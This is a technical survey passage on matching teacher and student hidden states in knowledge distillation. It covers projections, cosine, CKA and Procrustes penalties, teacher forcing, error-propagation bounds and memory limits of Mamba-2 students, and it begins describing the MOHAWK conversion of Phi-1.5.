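A penalty can match at least three vectors in each block: what the sequence mixer adds to the residual stream, what the MLP adds, and the running sum after both. Most penalties use the running sum, which papers often call the block's output. But that sum also includes everything earlier blocks added, which can hide a missing contribution. Suppose the teacher's sum has length 100 before the mixer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. If the student's sum lacks only that vector, its cosine similarity with the teacher's is still 0.9988.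 Comparing the mixers' outputs would show that the contribution is missing.

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, matched all three vectors in every block while distilling Pythia 2.8B, an open transformer, into the already trained Pythia 1.4B on 100 million tokens. The average score over nine benchmarks was 0.4232 with output distillation, 0.4291 with an added penalty on the running sum, and 0.4358 with the full method. The full method also uses a different output loss, so its gain over the running-sum penalty may not come from the extra vectors. With five times as much data, that gain disappeared: the full method scored 0.4264 and the running-sum penalty scored 0.4266.

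### The squared L2 loss and learned projections

The idea of training on a teacher's hidden states goes back to Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, who wanted to train image networks that were deeper and thinner than their teachers. They chose a middle layer in each network and minimised

$$\tfrac12\,\|h-r(\hat h)\|^2,$$

where $r$ is a small learned network, the regressor, that maps the student's narrower state to the teacher's width. This first stage trains $r$ and the student's layers up to the chosen one. The second stage drops $r$ and trains the whole student by output distillation, so nothing then holds the student to the match.

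On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a student with 8% of the teacher's parameters had an error rate of 1.9% when trained on labels, 0.65% with output distillation, and 0.51% with the hidden-state stage added. The larger benefit was that very deep students could be trained. Within a fixed computing budget, output distillation worked for networks of up to 7 layers and the two-stage method for networks of up to 13. Romero and colleagues concluded that the hidden-state stage gives training a better starting point. They also warned that matching a deep layer can over-constrain the student, so they chose a middle layer.

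Later methods usually keep the regressor as a single matrix, called a projection, and apply it to the student's states. *Improved Feature Distillation via Projector Ensemble* (2022) found that projecting the teacher's states instead worked less well, and suggested that this disrupts the teacher's states, which are more informative than the student's. *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) made the same observation. Both discard the projection after training, as is standard, so the finished student contains only the unprojected states, even though training matched the projected ones.

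The four-token teacher from the previous section has states $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. A student with states $(0.01,0)$, $(-0.01,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$ represents the first feature at a hundredth of the teacher's strength. A projection that multiplies the first coordinate by 100 brings the loss to zero, so the penalty no longer changes the student. A projection can also undo a rotation, but it cannot restore a feature that the student has lost, because no matrix can separate two identical states. A zero loss with a linear projection thus guarantees that the teacher's states can be read linearly from the student's on the training texts, but not that the student represents them strongly enough for its own later layers to use.

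The training equations show how the projection takes over the work. For student states $\hat H$, teacher states $H$ and a projection $W$, Miles and Mikolajczyk (2023), in *Understanding the Role of the Projector in Knowledge Distillation*, derive the projection's update as

$$\dot W=\hat H^\top H-\hat H^\top\hat H\,W.$$

Training the projection $W$ is gradient descent on an ordinary linear regression of the teacher's states $H$ on the student's states $\hat H$. The student's states receive the gradient step $(H-\hat HW)W^\top$, which corrects them only for what the regression has not explained. If the projection learns quickly, it removes every linear mismatch before the student has to adjust for it.

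A nonlinear projection can compensate for more of the difference between the student's states and the teacher's than a linear one can. Suppose the teacher represents whether exactly one of two conditions holds, while the student represents each condition separately. A small MLP can compute the teacher's feature from the student's two, so the loss can reach zero even though the student never computes that feature itself. Miles and Mikolajczyk found that the outputs of larger projection networks were less correlated with the student's states. They argue that such networks learn features that the student does not share, and they used a linear projection in their large experiments. They also report that a projection can raise accuracy considerably even when the widths already match, so removing it is not always an improvement.

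One remedy is to keep the projection orthogonal, as *VkD* (2024) does, so that it preserves the dot products between the student's states and cannot amplify a weak feature. Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) prove in *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* that, when the student's states span all of its dimensions, a zero projection loss implies equal dot products only if the projection is orthogonal, meaning that its rows are perpendicular and of length 1. *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?* (2025) instead avoids projections by aligning the two models only within a subspace relevant to the task.

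### Cosine, CKA and Procrustes penalties

The best-known cosine penalty comes from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that Sanh and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each token, it adds

$$1-\cos(h,\hat h)$$

to the loss. Without a projection, this requires equal widths, so DistilBERT saves parameters by having fewer layers. Its developers started the student from every second layer of the teacher. The penalty suits this start, because it keeps the hidden states pointing the way the copied layers expect.

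Adding a projection allows the teacher and student to have hidden states of different widths. *MTA* (2026) uses a learned linear projection with a cosine penalty at selected layers of a language model, giving more weight to tokens that matter more to the teacher. *TransMamba* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea across architectures, training Mamba image models with a vision transformer as teacher. It pads the narrower Mamba states with zeros, passes them through an MLP and compares them with the teacher's by cosine. Every student layer learns from the teacher's last layer, and layers that match it poorly get more weight. Because these Mamba models read an image in both directions, the method reverses the teacher's states for the backward direction. The design may suit classification, but it pushes even the student's earliest layers towards the teacher's final state, so the penalty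 contains no information about the teacher's intermediate layers. The MLP also makes a low loss weaker evidence that the student's own hidden states match the teacher's.

CKA can compare hidden states of different widths, so it needs no projection. Dasgupta and Cohn (2025), in *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching*, use the loss $1-\sqrt{\mathrm{CKA}}$, where CKA is the standard linear version. The square root doesn't change the optimum, but it makes the loss less sensitive near a perfect match. The student in the previous section that lost a feature had a CKA of 0.97, which gives a loss of only 0.015. To reduce the error from small samples, they sum the covariance matrices used in CKA over several batches before computing the score. Their BERT experiments use 40 batches of 32 texts.

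They compared this loss with an L2 loss through a learned linear projection and with no hidden-state loss at all. The table gives results for summarising news articles (BART, with a 440-million-parameter teacher) and translating English into Romanian (mBART, with a 610-million-parameter teacher). ROUGE-2, used for the summaries, and BLEU, used for the translations, both measure overlap with a human-written reference.

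| Task and student size | No hidden-state loss | L2 with projection | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 80M | 13.5 | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| Summaries, 100M | 15.1 | 14.1 | 16.5 |
| Summaries, 140M | 17.6 | 17.7 | 18.7 |
| Summaries, 239M | 20.3 | 20.7 | 21.3 |
| Translation, 122M | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
| Translation, 173M | 19.8 | 17.9 | 22.3 |
| Translation, 217M | 21.6 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Translation, 300M | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 |

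The teachers scored 21.8 and 27.0. CKA helped every student, and the smallest ones most. The projection helped only when the student was at least about a third of the teacher's size. The gap between the two methods was smaller with BERT, which was tested on classification tasks. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, a 67-million-parameter student scored 50.2 with CKA and 46.5 with the projection. With Flan-T5-3B as the teacher, no student trained with the projection converged, and two of the four CKA students converged only when they started from other trained students. Dasgupta and Cohn think a linear map cannot connect hidden states as different as those of a large and a small generative model.

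The comparison may understate how well the projection works, because every loss term had a weight of 1 and both methods used the same settings. The CKA loss cannot exceed 1, whereas an L2 loss has no fixed scale, so the projection might have needed a different weight. All the students were also narrower than their teachers and started from random weights or from other students, so the results may not apply to a converted model that has the same width as its teacher and starts with the teacher's MLPs.

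Bhattarai and colleagues propose the Procrustes distance as a penalty instead. In a synthetic test, they took about 22,000 nearly perpendicular vectors in 1,000 dimensions as the teacher's features and optimised student vectors in 500 dimensions. Training with CKA brought its loss close to zero, but the number of nearly perpendicular student vectors fell sharply. The Procrustes penalty preserved more of them. For BERT students with one matched layer, the CoLA score was 51.5 without a hidden-state loss, 52.0 with CKA and 55.0 with Procrustes. The advantage almost disappeared when they distilled OPT-13B into OPT-1.3B to follow instructions, where Procrustes scored 11.11 against 11.00 on one test and 17.59 against 17.57 on another.

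The choice of penalty also matters for layers copied from the teacher, because they work only on states in the teacher's coordinates, as the rotated student showed. A zero L2 loss without a projection guarantees such states, but a zero CKA or Procrustes loss does not. A zero cosine loss fixes each state's direction but not its length, and if a state is too long, whatever later layers add to it has a smaller relative effect. A student that starts with the teacher's coordinates may well keep them under a CKA penalty because output distillation favors them, but the CKA penalty does not ensure this.

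### Whose hidden states each block receives

In all the methods above, a student block receives its input from the student's earlier blocks. The alternative is layerwise teacher forcing, which feeds each student block the hidden state that the teacher produced and trains it to produce the teacher's next one. If $\hat f_l$ is the student's $l$-th block, the two L2 penalties are

$$\sum_l\|\hat f_l(h_{l-1})-h_l\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_l\|\hat f_l(\hat h_{l-1})-h_l\|^2.$$

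The penalty can be computed by giving student layer $l$ either the teacher's state $h_{l-1}$ or the student's own state $\hat h_{l-1}$ as input. MOHAWK's hidden-state stage uses the teacher's state.

With teacher forcing, each block trains independently, so all blocks can train in parallel, and an untrained early block can't corrupt the input of a later one. But no block is trained on the errors it will receive in the assembled student. If each of 32 blocks makes an error of 1% and passes earlier errors on at full size, the total can reach 32%. A later stage of end-to-end training can reduce this error.

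The two penalties also differ in what they encourage a block to compute. Write $g_l$ for what the teacher's block adds to the residual stream and $\hat g_l$ for what the student's block adds. Under teacher forcing, the shared input cancels and the error is $\hat g_l(h_{l-1})-g_l(h_{l-1})$. Matching the running sum is then the same as matching the block's own contribution. When the student uses its own states, the error becomes

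$$\hat h_l-h_l=(\hat h_{l-1}-h_{l-1})+\big(\hat g_l(\hat h_{l-1})-g_l(h_{l-1})\big).$$

A block can now lower the penalty by cancelling an earlier block's mistake, which the teacher's block does not have to do. This may produce a better student overall, but it gives less reason to think that corresponding blocks perform the same computation.

Teacher forcing also limits the other choices. The student needs the teacher's width, or a map into it, and a block for each step from one teacher state to the next. Teacher forcing does not combine well with CKA, because blocks trained separately with CKA could each produce output in a different rotation. The next block, trained only on inputs in the teacher's coordinates, could not use that output.

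### When hidden-state losses did not help

Matching hidden states without matching outputs works badly. Bhattarai and colleagues call the result "disastrous". With only a hidden-state loss, their BERT students scored 10.7 to 11.9 on CoLA, against 51.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. This is partly because a loss on hidden states sends no gradient to the layers above them, so the student's classifier never learned the task. A converted student that inherits the teacher's output matrix would be less affected.

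Chen and colleagues found that matching hidden states can hurt a student whose architecture differs from the teacher's. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a small Mamba model reached 84.48% accuracy without distillation, 84.36% with output distillation and only 78.56% with a loss on hidden states. They suspect that constraining only the last layer left the intermediate layers inconsistent with the teacher's. Their full method, which matches more layers, reached 87.10%, but it also copies weights from the teacher, so the result doesn't show how much matching more layers helped.

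Matching also failed to help in some of the tests by Yu and colleagues. On DART, where the model turns structured data into text, students with random initial weights scored 38.8 without matching and 32.6 to 33.9 with it, however the layers were paired. The researchers suspect overfitting. In translation, students that started from copied weights scored 22.4 without matching, and only normal pairing raised the score, to 22.7.

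In *CAFE*, Liu, Moratelli and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why a penalty may add nothing. They compressed a speech recogniser with 600 million parameters into a student with 254 million, starting from a pruned copy of the teacher. With output distillation, the student got 9.85% of words wrong on English tests and 7.24% on tests in other languages. A projection loss modelled on *VkD* changed these to 10.18% and 7.22%. CKA lowered the error in other languages to 6.83% but raised it in English to 11.25%.

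The projection loss stopped falling soon after training began. The student's width of 640 dimensions was enough to capture about 99% of the variation in the teacher's states, so lack of room was not the cause. The projection loss's gradient was almost perpendicular to that of the main task, with a cosine of 0.009, whereas CKA's had a small positive cosine of 0.087. Unrelated directions in a very large space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the projection loss was probably irrelevant to the task rather than opposed to it. Liu and colleagues attribute the damage from the CKA loss to the mix of languages in the training data. English made up only 13.6% of the audio frames, so the penalty mostly reflected other languages, yet it changed weights that English also used. Removing English from the CKA loss did not help. Confining the CKA gradient to small added modules that English speech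 bypasses reduced the average error over both groups of tests from 8.55% to 8.02%, whereas the same modules without a CKA loss gave 8.51%.

In their runs without output distillation, the CKA between teacher and student rose from 0.49 to between 0.83 and 0.87, whether the added penalty was CKA or either of two projection losses. The two projection losses led to similar CKA even though their gradients differed in size by a factor of about 200, which suggests that ordinary training on the task produced most of the alignment. A study therefore needs a control trained without the penalty before it can attribute the student's final similarity to that penalty.

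## What can be proved about an aligned student

Layerwise teacher forcing controls the error of each student block but not the error of the assembled student. A short calculation gives a bound on how far the two can differ.

### How block errors add up

Let $h_l$ be the teacher's hidden states after block $l$, taken over a whole text, and $\hat h_l$ those of the assembled student, whose $l$-th block is $\hat f_l$. Suppose that, given the teacher's states as input, every student block comes within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's next states:

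$$\|\hat f_l(h_{l-1})-h_l\|\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose also that a student block amplifies any change in its input at most $L$ times. To find the error $e_l=\|\hat h_l-h_l\|$, add and subtract the state that the student's block would produce from the teacher's input, then apply the triangle inequality:

$$e_l\le\|\hat f_l(\hat h_{l-1})-\hat f_l(h_{l-1})\|+\|\hat f_l(h_{l-1})-h_l\|\le L\,e_{l-1}+\varepsilon.$$

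If both models use the same embeddings, $e_0=0$. The error is then at most $\varepsilon$ after one block, $L\varepsilon+\varepsilon$ after two, and after $n$ blocks

$$e_n\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{n-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}.$$

With 24 blocks and $L=1.1$, the bound is about $88\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% of a hidden state's length, the final error could be as large as 88% of that length. The bound depends heavily on $L$. It is $9\varepsilon$ for $L=0.9$, $24\varepsilon$ for $L=1$ and about $34{,}000\varepsilon$ for $L=1.5$.

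Versions of this argument are common in work on compressing networks. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) bounds the final error by a sum of the layers' errors, each multiplied by the norms of all later layers' weight matrices. These multipliers can be huge, but the network's output grows by the same factor, so the relative error stays manageable. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) applies the argument to transformer blocks under quantization (rounding a model's weights to fewer bits). A block adds an update to its input, so it amplifies errors by a factor of at most $1+K$, where $K$ is the amplification factor of the update alone.

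Teacher forcing lowers $\varepsilon$ but does not train the student's blocks to keep $L$ small. If the proof instead adds and subtracts the teacher's block applied to the student's state, it gives the same bound with the teacher's $L$, which is fixed before training starts. But the student's blocks must then match the teacher's to within $\varepsilon$ on the student's own states, which is one reason some methods train on those states.

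No single $L$ covers every input to an attention layer. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention can amplify changes without limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A finite $L$ exists if the inputs are bounded, but it can grow with the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) bounds it by a constant times the square root of the number of tokens. The values it measured in BERT and GPT-2 on real text grew roughly as the fourth root, so a text 16 times as long would double $L$. Inputs built to be difficult reached the square-root rate.

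The bound is also a worst case, reached only if all the errors point the same way. If 24 errors of size $\varepsilon$ were perpendicular to one another and kept their size through later blocks, their total would be $\sqrt{24}\,\varepsilon$, or about $4.9\varepsilon$ instead of $24\varepsilon$. In quantized transformers, the errors often partly cancel. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) found that the error in a block's update tends to point against the error already present in its input. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the middle layers of smaller Qwen3 models kept amplifying errors, while those of larger ones mostly preserved or slightly reduced them. These results may not carry over to a converted student, because a new sequence mixer introduces different errors than rounding weights does.

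Even a small bound holds only for texts on which every block's error is within $\varepsilon$, whereas training lowers the average error over the training texts. An average error of 0.01 could mean an error of 1 on one token in a hundred, and those could be the tokens for which the teacher retrieves a name from much earlier in the text. On unfamiliar texts, the errors may be larger everywhere. The derivation also considers only each block's inputs and outputs, not how the block computes them. The mixing weights $(0.25, 0.5, 1)$ and $(0.75, 0, 0)$ from the three-token example gave the same output, so either would satisfy the bound on that text.

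### Equal outputs with different hidden states

Output distillation would be enough to align the hidden states if only one set of hidden states could produce the teacher's outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this is from true in the simplest network with a hidden layer. It computes

$$\hat y=W_2W_1x,$$

with hidden state $h=W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The hidden state becomes $Qh$, but the output doesn't change, since

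$$W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x=W_2W_1x.$$

The four-token teacher used earlier had the states $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. If $Q$ divides the second coordinate by 100 and the next layer multiplies it by 100, the outputs stay identical. The CKA between the old and new states falls to 0.24, while the canonical correlations remain 1.

A wide hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that don't matter for the task, as long as the second layer ignores them or cancels their effect. Braun and colleagues derived a formula for every optimal solution and found that the hidden states can take almost any arrangement. In a task that places items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden states in the shape of an elephant, without changing the network's answers. In a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units trained on MNIST, they made the hidden states for 1,024 images form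 a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

The reverse also holds: two networks with the same $W_1$ have identical hidden states, but different choices of $W_2$ make them compute different functions.

Some additional requirements narrow the choice of hidden states. Among all optimal solutions, those that minimise the total squared size of the weights, $\|W_1\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$, have the same hidden states as one another up to a rotation or reflection. The solutions that minimise $\|H\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$, where $H$ holds the hidden states for the training inputs, also match one another in this way. The two requirements generally select different hidden states, but they agree when the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

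Braun and colleagues then asked what might push a network towards such solutions. Good performance on new data does not, and neither does robustness to noise in the input, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to noise in the weights does. An error in $W_2$ gets multiplied by the hidden state, and an error in $W_1$ gets multiplied by $W_2$, so for suitably scaled noise the expected loss is

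$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|H\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2+c\right),$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples and $c$ is a constant. Only the solutions with the smallest hidden states and output weights in this sense minimise it. Regularisation that favours small weights might have a similar effect in larger networks, though the proofs cover only two linear layers. They also describe which solutions exist, not which ones training reaches. A converted student starts from the teacher's weights, so an elephant-shaped solution is unlikely.

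The same freedom exists inside a Mamba-2 layer. Multiplying every $B_t$ by an invertible matrix $Q$ and every $C_t$ by the inverse transpose of $Q$ changes the recurrent state from $h_t$ to $Qh_t$, but leaves every product $C_i^\top B_j$, and therefore the whole mixing matrix, unchanged. Two students can therefore mix tokens identically even if their recurrent states look unrelated when compared coordinate by coordinate.

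These results also complicate using linear regression to check a student. When Braun and colleagues predicted one network's hidden states from another's, the fit depended mainly on whether each network carried irrelevant information, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. A student that dropped all the irrelevant information in the teacher's hidden states would score badly on such a test.

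### Nearly equal outputs

Language models leave less freedom at their last layer than Braun's networks do. Write $f(x)$ for the last hidden state after text $x$, following any final normalisation, and $g(y)$ for the output matrix's vector for token $y$. The model's probabilities are

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}.$$

Comparing each token with a reference token $y_0$ removes the denominator:

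$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)^\top\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

Suppose a student of the same width gives exactly the teacher's probabilities for every text. Take as many tokens as the hidden state has coordinates, and put the teacher's vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ in the columns of a matrix $G$ and the student's in $\hat G$. Then $G^\top f(x)=\hat G^\top\hat f(x)$, so if $G$ is invertible,

$$f(x)=(G^\top)^{-1}\hat G^\top\hat f(x).$$

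One linear map therefore converts the student's last hidden state into the teacher's for every text. This requires the token vectors to span the whole space, which is easy when a vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and a hidden state has a few thousand coordinates. Every direction in the last hidden state then affects some token's probability, so the state can't hold information that is irrelevant to the prediction. If a converted student keeps the teacher's output matrix, then $G=\hat G$ and the last hidden states must be equal.

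Training never makes the student's probabilities exactly equal to the teacher's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' hidden states can be far from linearly related even when their probabilities are close in KL divergence. In their construction, each text's hidden state is closest in direction to the vector of its most likely token. A second model arranges the token vectors in a different order around the space and moves each cluster of hidden states along with its token. If the token vectors are long, both models are almost certain of the same token for every text, so their KL divergence is close to zero, although no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As the length of the token vectors rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation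 never exceeded 0.001.

KL divergence weights the difference in each token's log-probability by the teacher's probability for that token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million and the student one in a trillion, their log-probabilities differ by 13.8, but that token adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence. The student's hidden states can therefore differ a great deal from the teacher's in directions that affect only unlikely tokens, while the divergence stays small. A shared output matrix rules out the rearrangement in Nielsen's proof but doesn't prevent these differences.

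A similar result appeared in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional hidden states at the last layer. In one model the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without producing nearly equal outputs.

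A different distance between output distributions does guarantee similar hidden states when it is small enough. It is the largest variation in the difference between the two models' rescaled log-probabilities, over nearly all tokens, including unlikely ones. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the last hidden states is at most $2d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is their width. The measure ignores linear changes that don't affect the outputs. A bound above 1 is uninformative, so for a width of 4,096 the bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00012. None of the CIFAR-10 models were close enough for it to apply.

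Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this distance with a simpler one. A token's logit is its score before the softmax, $f(x)^\top g(y)$, centred so that the scores for each text average zero. The squared logit distance is the expected squared difference between the two models' vectors of logits, $u$ and $\hat u$:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2=\mathbb E_x\|u(x)-\hat u(x)\|^2.$$

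They proved that the mean canonical correlation between the last hidden states is at least

$$1-\frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{d\,\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the teacher's logits in the weakest of the $d$ directions along which they vary. A feature with little effect on the logits makes $\mu$ small and the guarantee weak. A similar bound covers linear probes: a concept that a probe can read from the teacher's last hidden state remains readable from the student's, with an error that shrinks with the squared logit distance.

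The logit distance also controls the KL divergence, which is at most half its square. The opposite direction is much weaker. If every token has a probability of at least $\tau$ under both models,

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, and the factor in front of the KL divergence is then about 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001, an excellent result for distillation, guarantees only that the squared logit distance is at most about 23,000.

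The difference between the two losses was large in experiments with small image models. In one test, the teacher learned to identify 33 kinds of birds and an attribute of each image, such as the colour of the bird's crest. Its students learned only from its predictions about the kind of bird.

| Model | Accuracy on kind of bird | Accuracy of linear probe for attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
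|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give 0.03, so the KL student had lost nearly all information about it while identifying the birds slightly better than its teacher. The students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence than the student trained on it directly, so they were slightly better copies of the teacher, and part of the gap may come from how easily each loss trains. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models, where matching the logits of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens could also teach the student noise.

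All of these guarantees apply only to the last hidden state. Extending them to earlier layers would require knowing which changes to an intermediate state leave the output unchanged, and Nielsen and colleagues describe this as an open problem. An alignment penalty at those layers imposes a constraint that no known theorem derives from the outputs.

### Fixed and refitted readouts

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) proved in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that similar representations imply similar function. This appears to contradict Braun and colleagues, whose networks could have identical hidden states but different outputs.

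Almudévar and Ortega define both kinds of similarity by what the states contain. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the two models' hidden states for an input $X$. The states are representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks:

$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0.$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another once a third is known. Functional similarity for a task is defined the same way, with the correct answer $Y$ in place of the input $X$. Since the input determines the answer, states with the same information about the input must have the same information about the answer. The converse fails because two models can both keep everything relevant to the task but discard different irrelevant details.

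The result also holds when readers are limited to a simple class, such as linear maps, provided that composing two of them gives another reader in the class. If a linear map turns $Z_1$ into $Z_2$ exactly, then applying that map followed by any linear readout of $Z_2$ gives a linear readout of $Z_1$ with the same output. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, nearly perfect linear prediction in both directions almost always came with nearly equal accuracy, but high functional similarity was also common where prediction was poor. All the pairs came from the same broad type of network, and none of the models was a transformer.

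The apparent contradiction comes from two different ways of handling the readout, the part of the network that turns hidden states into outputs. Suppose the four-token teacher adds its two coordinates, giving the outputs 1, −1, 2 and −2. A student with identical hidden states subtracts the second coordinate from the first, giving 1, −1, −2 and 2, so it is wrong on the last two tokens. Refitting its readout would correct both, and in this sense Almudévar and Ortega call the two networks functionally similar. Braun and colleagues compare the networks with their existing readouts.

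A theorem by Insulla and colleagues covers an intermediate case, in which the later part of one network stays fixed and a fitted map translates the other network's states into it. If the fixed part amplifies changes in its input by only a limited amount, high kernel alignment (the uncentred version of CKA) limits how much the combined network's loss can exceed the original's.

For a converted student, whether equal hidden states guarantee equal outputs depends on the layer. At the last hidden state, the readout is a frozen copy of the teacher's output matrix, so equal states give equal outputs. At block 10, the readout includes all the later blocks, including sequence mixers that differ from the teacher's. A perfect match there does not guarantee equal outputs unless those mixers also process the matched states as the teacher would.

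### The limits of a fixed-size memory

The error bound at the start of this section is useful only if training can make $\varepsilon$ small. This is not always possible when a student with a fixed-size recurrent state has to match a layer that recalls exact details from a long text.

A state of $m$ numbers stored at $p$ bits each has at most $2^{mp}$ possible values. If two different texts leave the model in the same state, it must treat every continuation of them identically. With a vocabulary of $|\mathcal V|$ tokens, there are $|\mathcal V|^T$ texts of length $T$, so some texts must share a state once

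$$T>\frac{mp}{\log_2|\mathcal V|}.$$

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, applied this argument to copying. A model reads a string of random tokens and must then repeat it. Since everything it writes depends on its state at the end of the string, it can copy at most one string per state, and its error rate is at least

$$1-\frac{2^{mp}}{|\mathcal V|^T}.$$

Each token beyond the limit divides the best possible success rate by the size of the vocabulary. The proof holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, so larger MLPs cannot help. A two-block transformer, by contrast, can copy very long strings by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and writing the token that followed them. The width it needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, although its key-value cache still grows with the string.

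By this count, the states of real models can hold many tokens. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 numbers at 32 bits can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A Mamba-2 layer with 4,096 value coordinates, each with a state of 128 numbers at 16 bits, has room for about 537,000 tokens. But a model may not learn to use this capacity. Mamba models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on strings of up to 50 tokens failed on strings only slightly longer.

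Reproducing an attention layer's outputs can take far more memory than remembering the tokens. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves that any method that reproduces these outputs for arbitrary keys and values, even approximately, needs memory proportional to the number of tokens times the width of the keys and values, unless that width is very small. The proof stores a table of bits in the value vectors, one row per token, and gives the tokens nearly perpendicular keys. A query that is a large multiple of one key then puts almost all its weight on that token, so the output reveals that token's row. Since a later query can recover any bit in the table, the memory must contain the whole table.

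By this count, an error-free version of the Mamba-2 layer above can store only 2,048 tokens, even if each of the 4,096 value coordinates carries a single bit. This is also a worst case, because a trained model computes its values from the text, so they contain no more information than the text, and many attention heads never need to retrieve arbitrary details.

The Mamba-2 recurrence puts a stricter limit on how closely the student's mixing matrix can match the teacher's. In the block of the student's matrix that connects a group of later tokens to a group of earlier ones, each entry is a product of $C_i$, $B_j$ and the forgetting factors between them. The block therefore factors into two matrices with inner dimension $N$, the size of the recurrent state, and its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most $N$. If each of 1,024 later tokens looks up a different earlier token,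 the teacher's block has rank 1,024. With $N=128$, even the best approximation leaves 87.5% of its squared norm unexplained. A penalty on hidden states might not detect this mismatch on one text, since different mixing weights can give the same outputs. The mismatch would appear if the values changed while the lookups stayed the same.

A hybrid student avoids the storage limit because its remaining softmax attention layers keep the keys and values of every token. Each replaced layer is still limited, so the student may do its recall in different layers from the teacher. It could then match the teacher's outputs on a task even though some of its hidden states cannot match the teacher's.

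Adding linear layers cannot always make up for missing attention layers. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model must perform $k$ lookups in a row, each depending on the previous result, without writing down intermediate results. A transformer with $k+1$ attention layers can solve it efficiently, but once the text is long enough relative to the model's size, a hybrid with $k-1$ attention layers cannot, even with $2^{3k^2}$ linear layers after each of them. For $k=2$, three attention layers are enough, while one attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers is not. The result covers any linear layer that works as a recurrence, including Mamba.

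The proof applies only to extremely long texts. When $k=2$, the product of the number of heads, their width and the bits per number must be at most $T^{1/1024}$. For a model with 32 heads of width 128 at 16 bits, the text would need at least $2^{16384}$ tokens. Ye and colleagues describe the task as theoretical and leave its practical implications to experiment.

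## The MOHAWK experiments, stage by stage

We need experiments, rather than proofs, to find out how closely a trained Mamba-2 layer can follow a real attention layer and how much any shortfall matters. Bick and colleagues ran such experiments in the 2024 study that introduced MOHAWK. They converted a transformer in three stages, then repeated the conversion with some stages left out, so the results can be compared to see what hidden-state matching contributes. *Llamba* (2025) later applied the method to Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, and *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) used it to train hybrid students.

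### A student built to resemble its teacher

The teacher was Phi-1.5, a Microsoft transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 blocks that was strong for its size at the time. In each block, the attention layer and the MLP both take the block's input and add their outputs to the residual stream, whereas in most transformers the MLP takes the result of the attention layer. The student, Phi-Mamba, keeps this parallel layout but replaces each attention layer with a Mamba-2 mixer.

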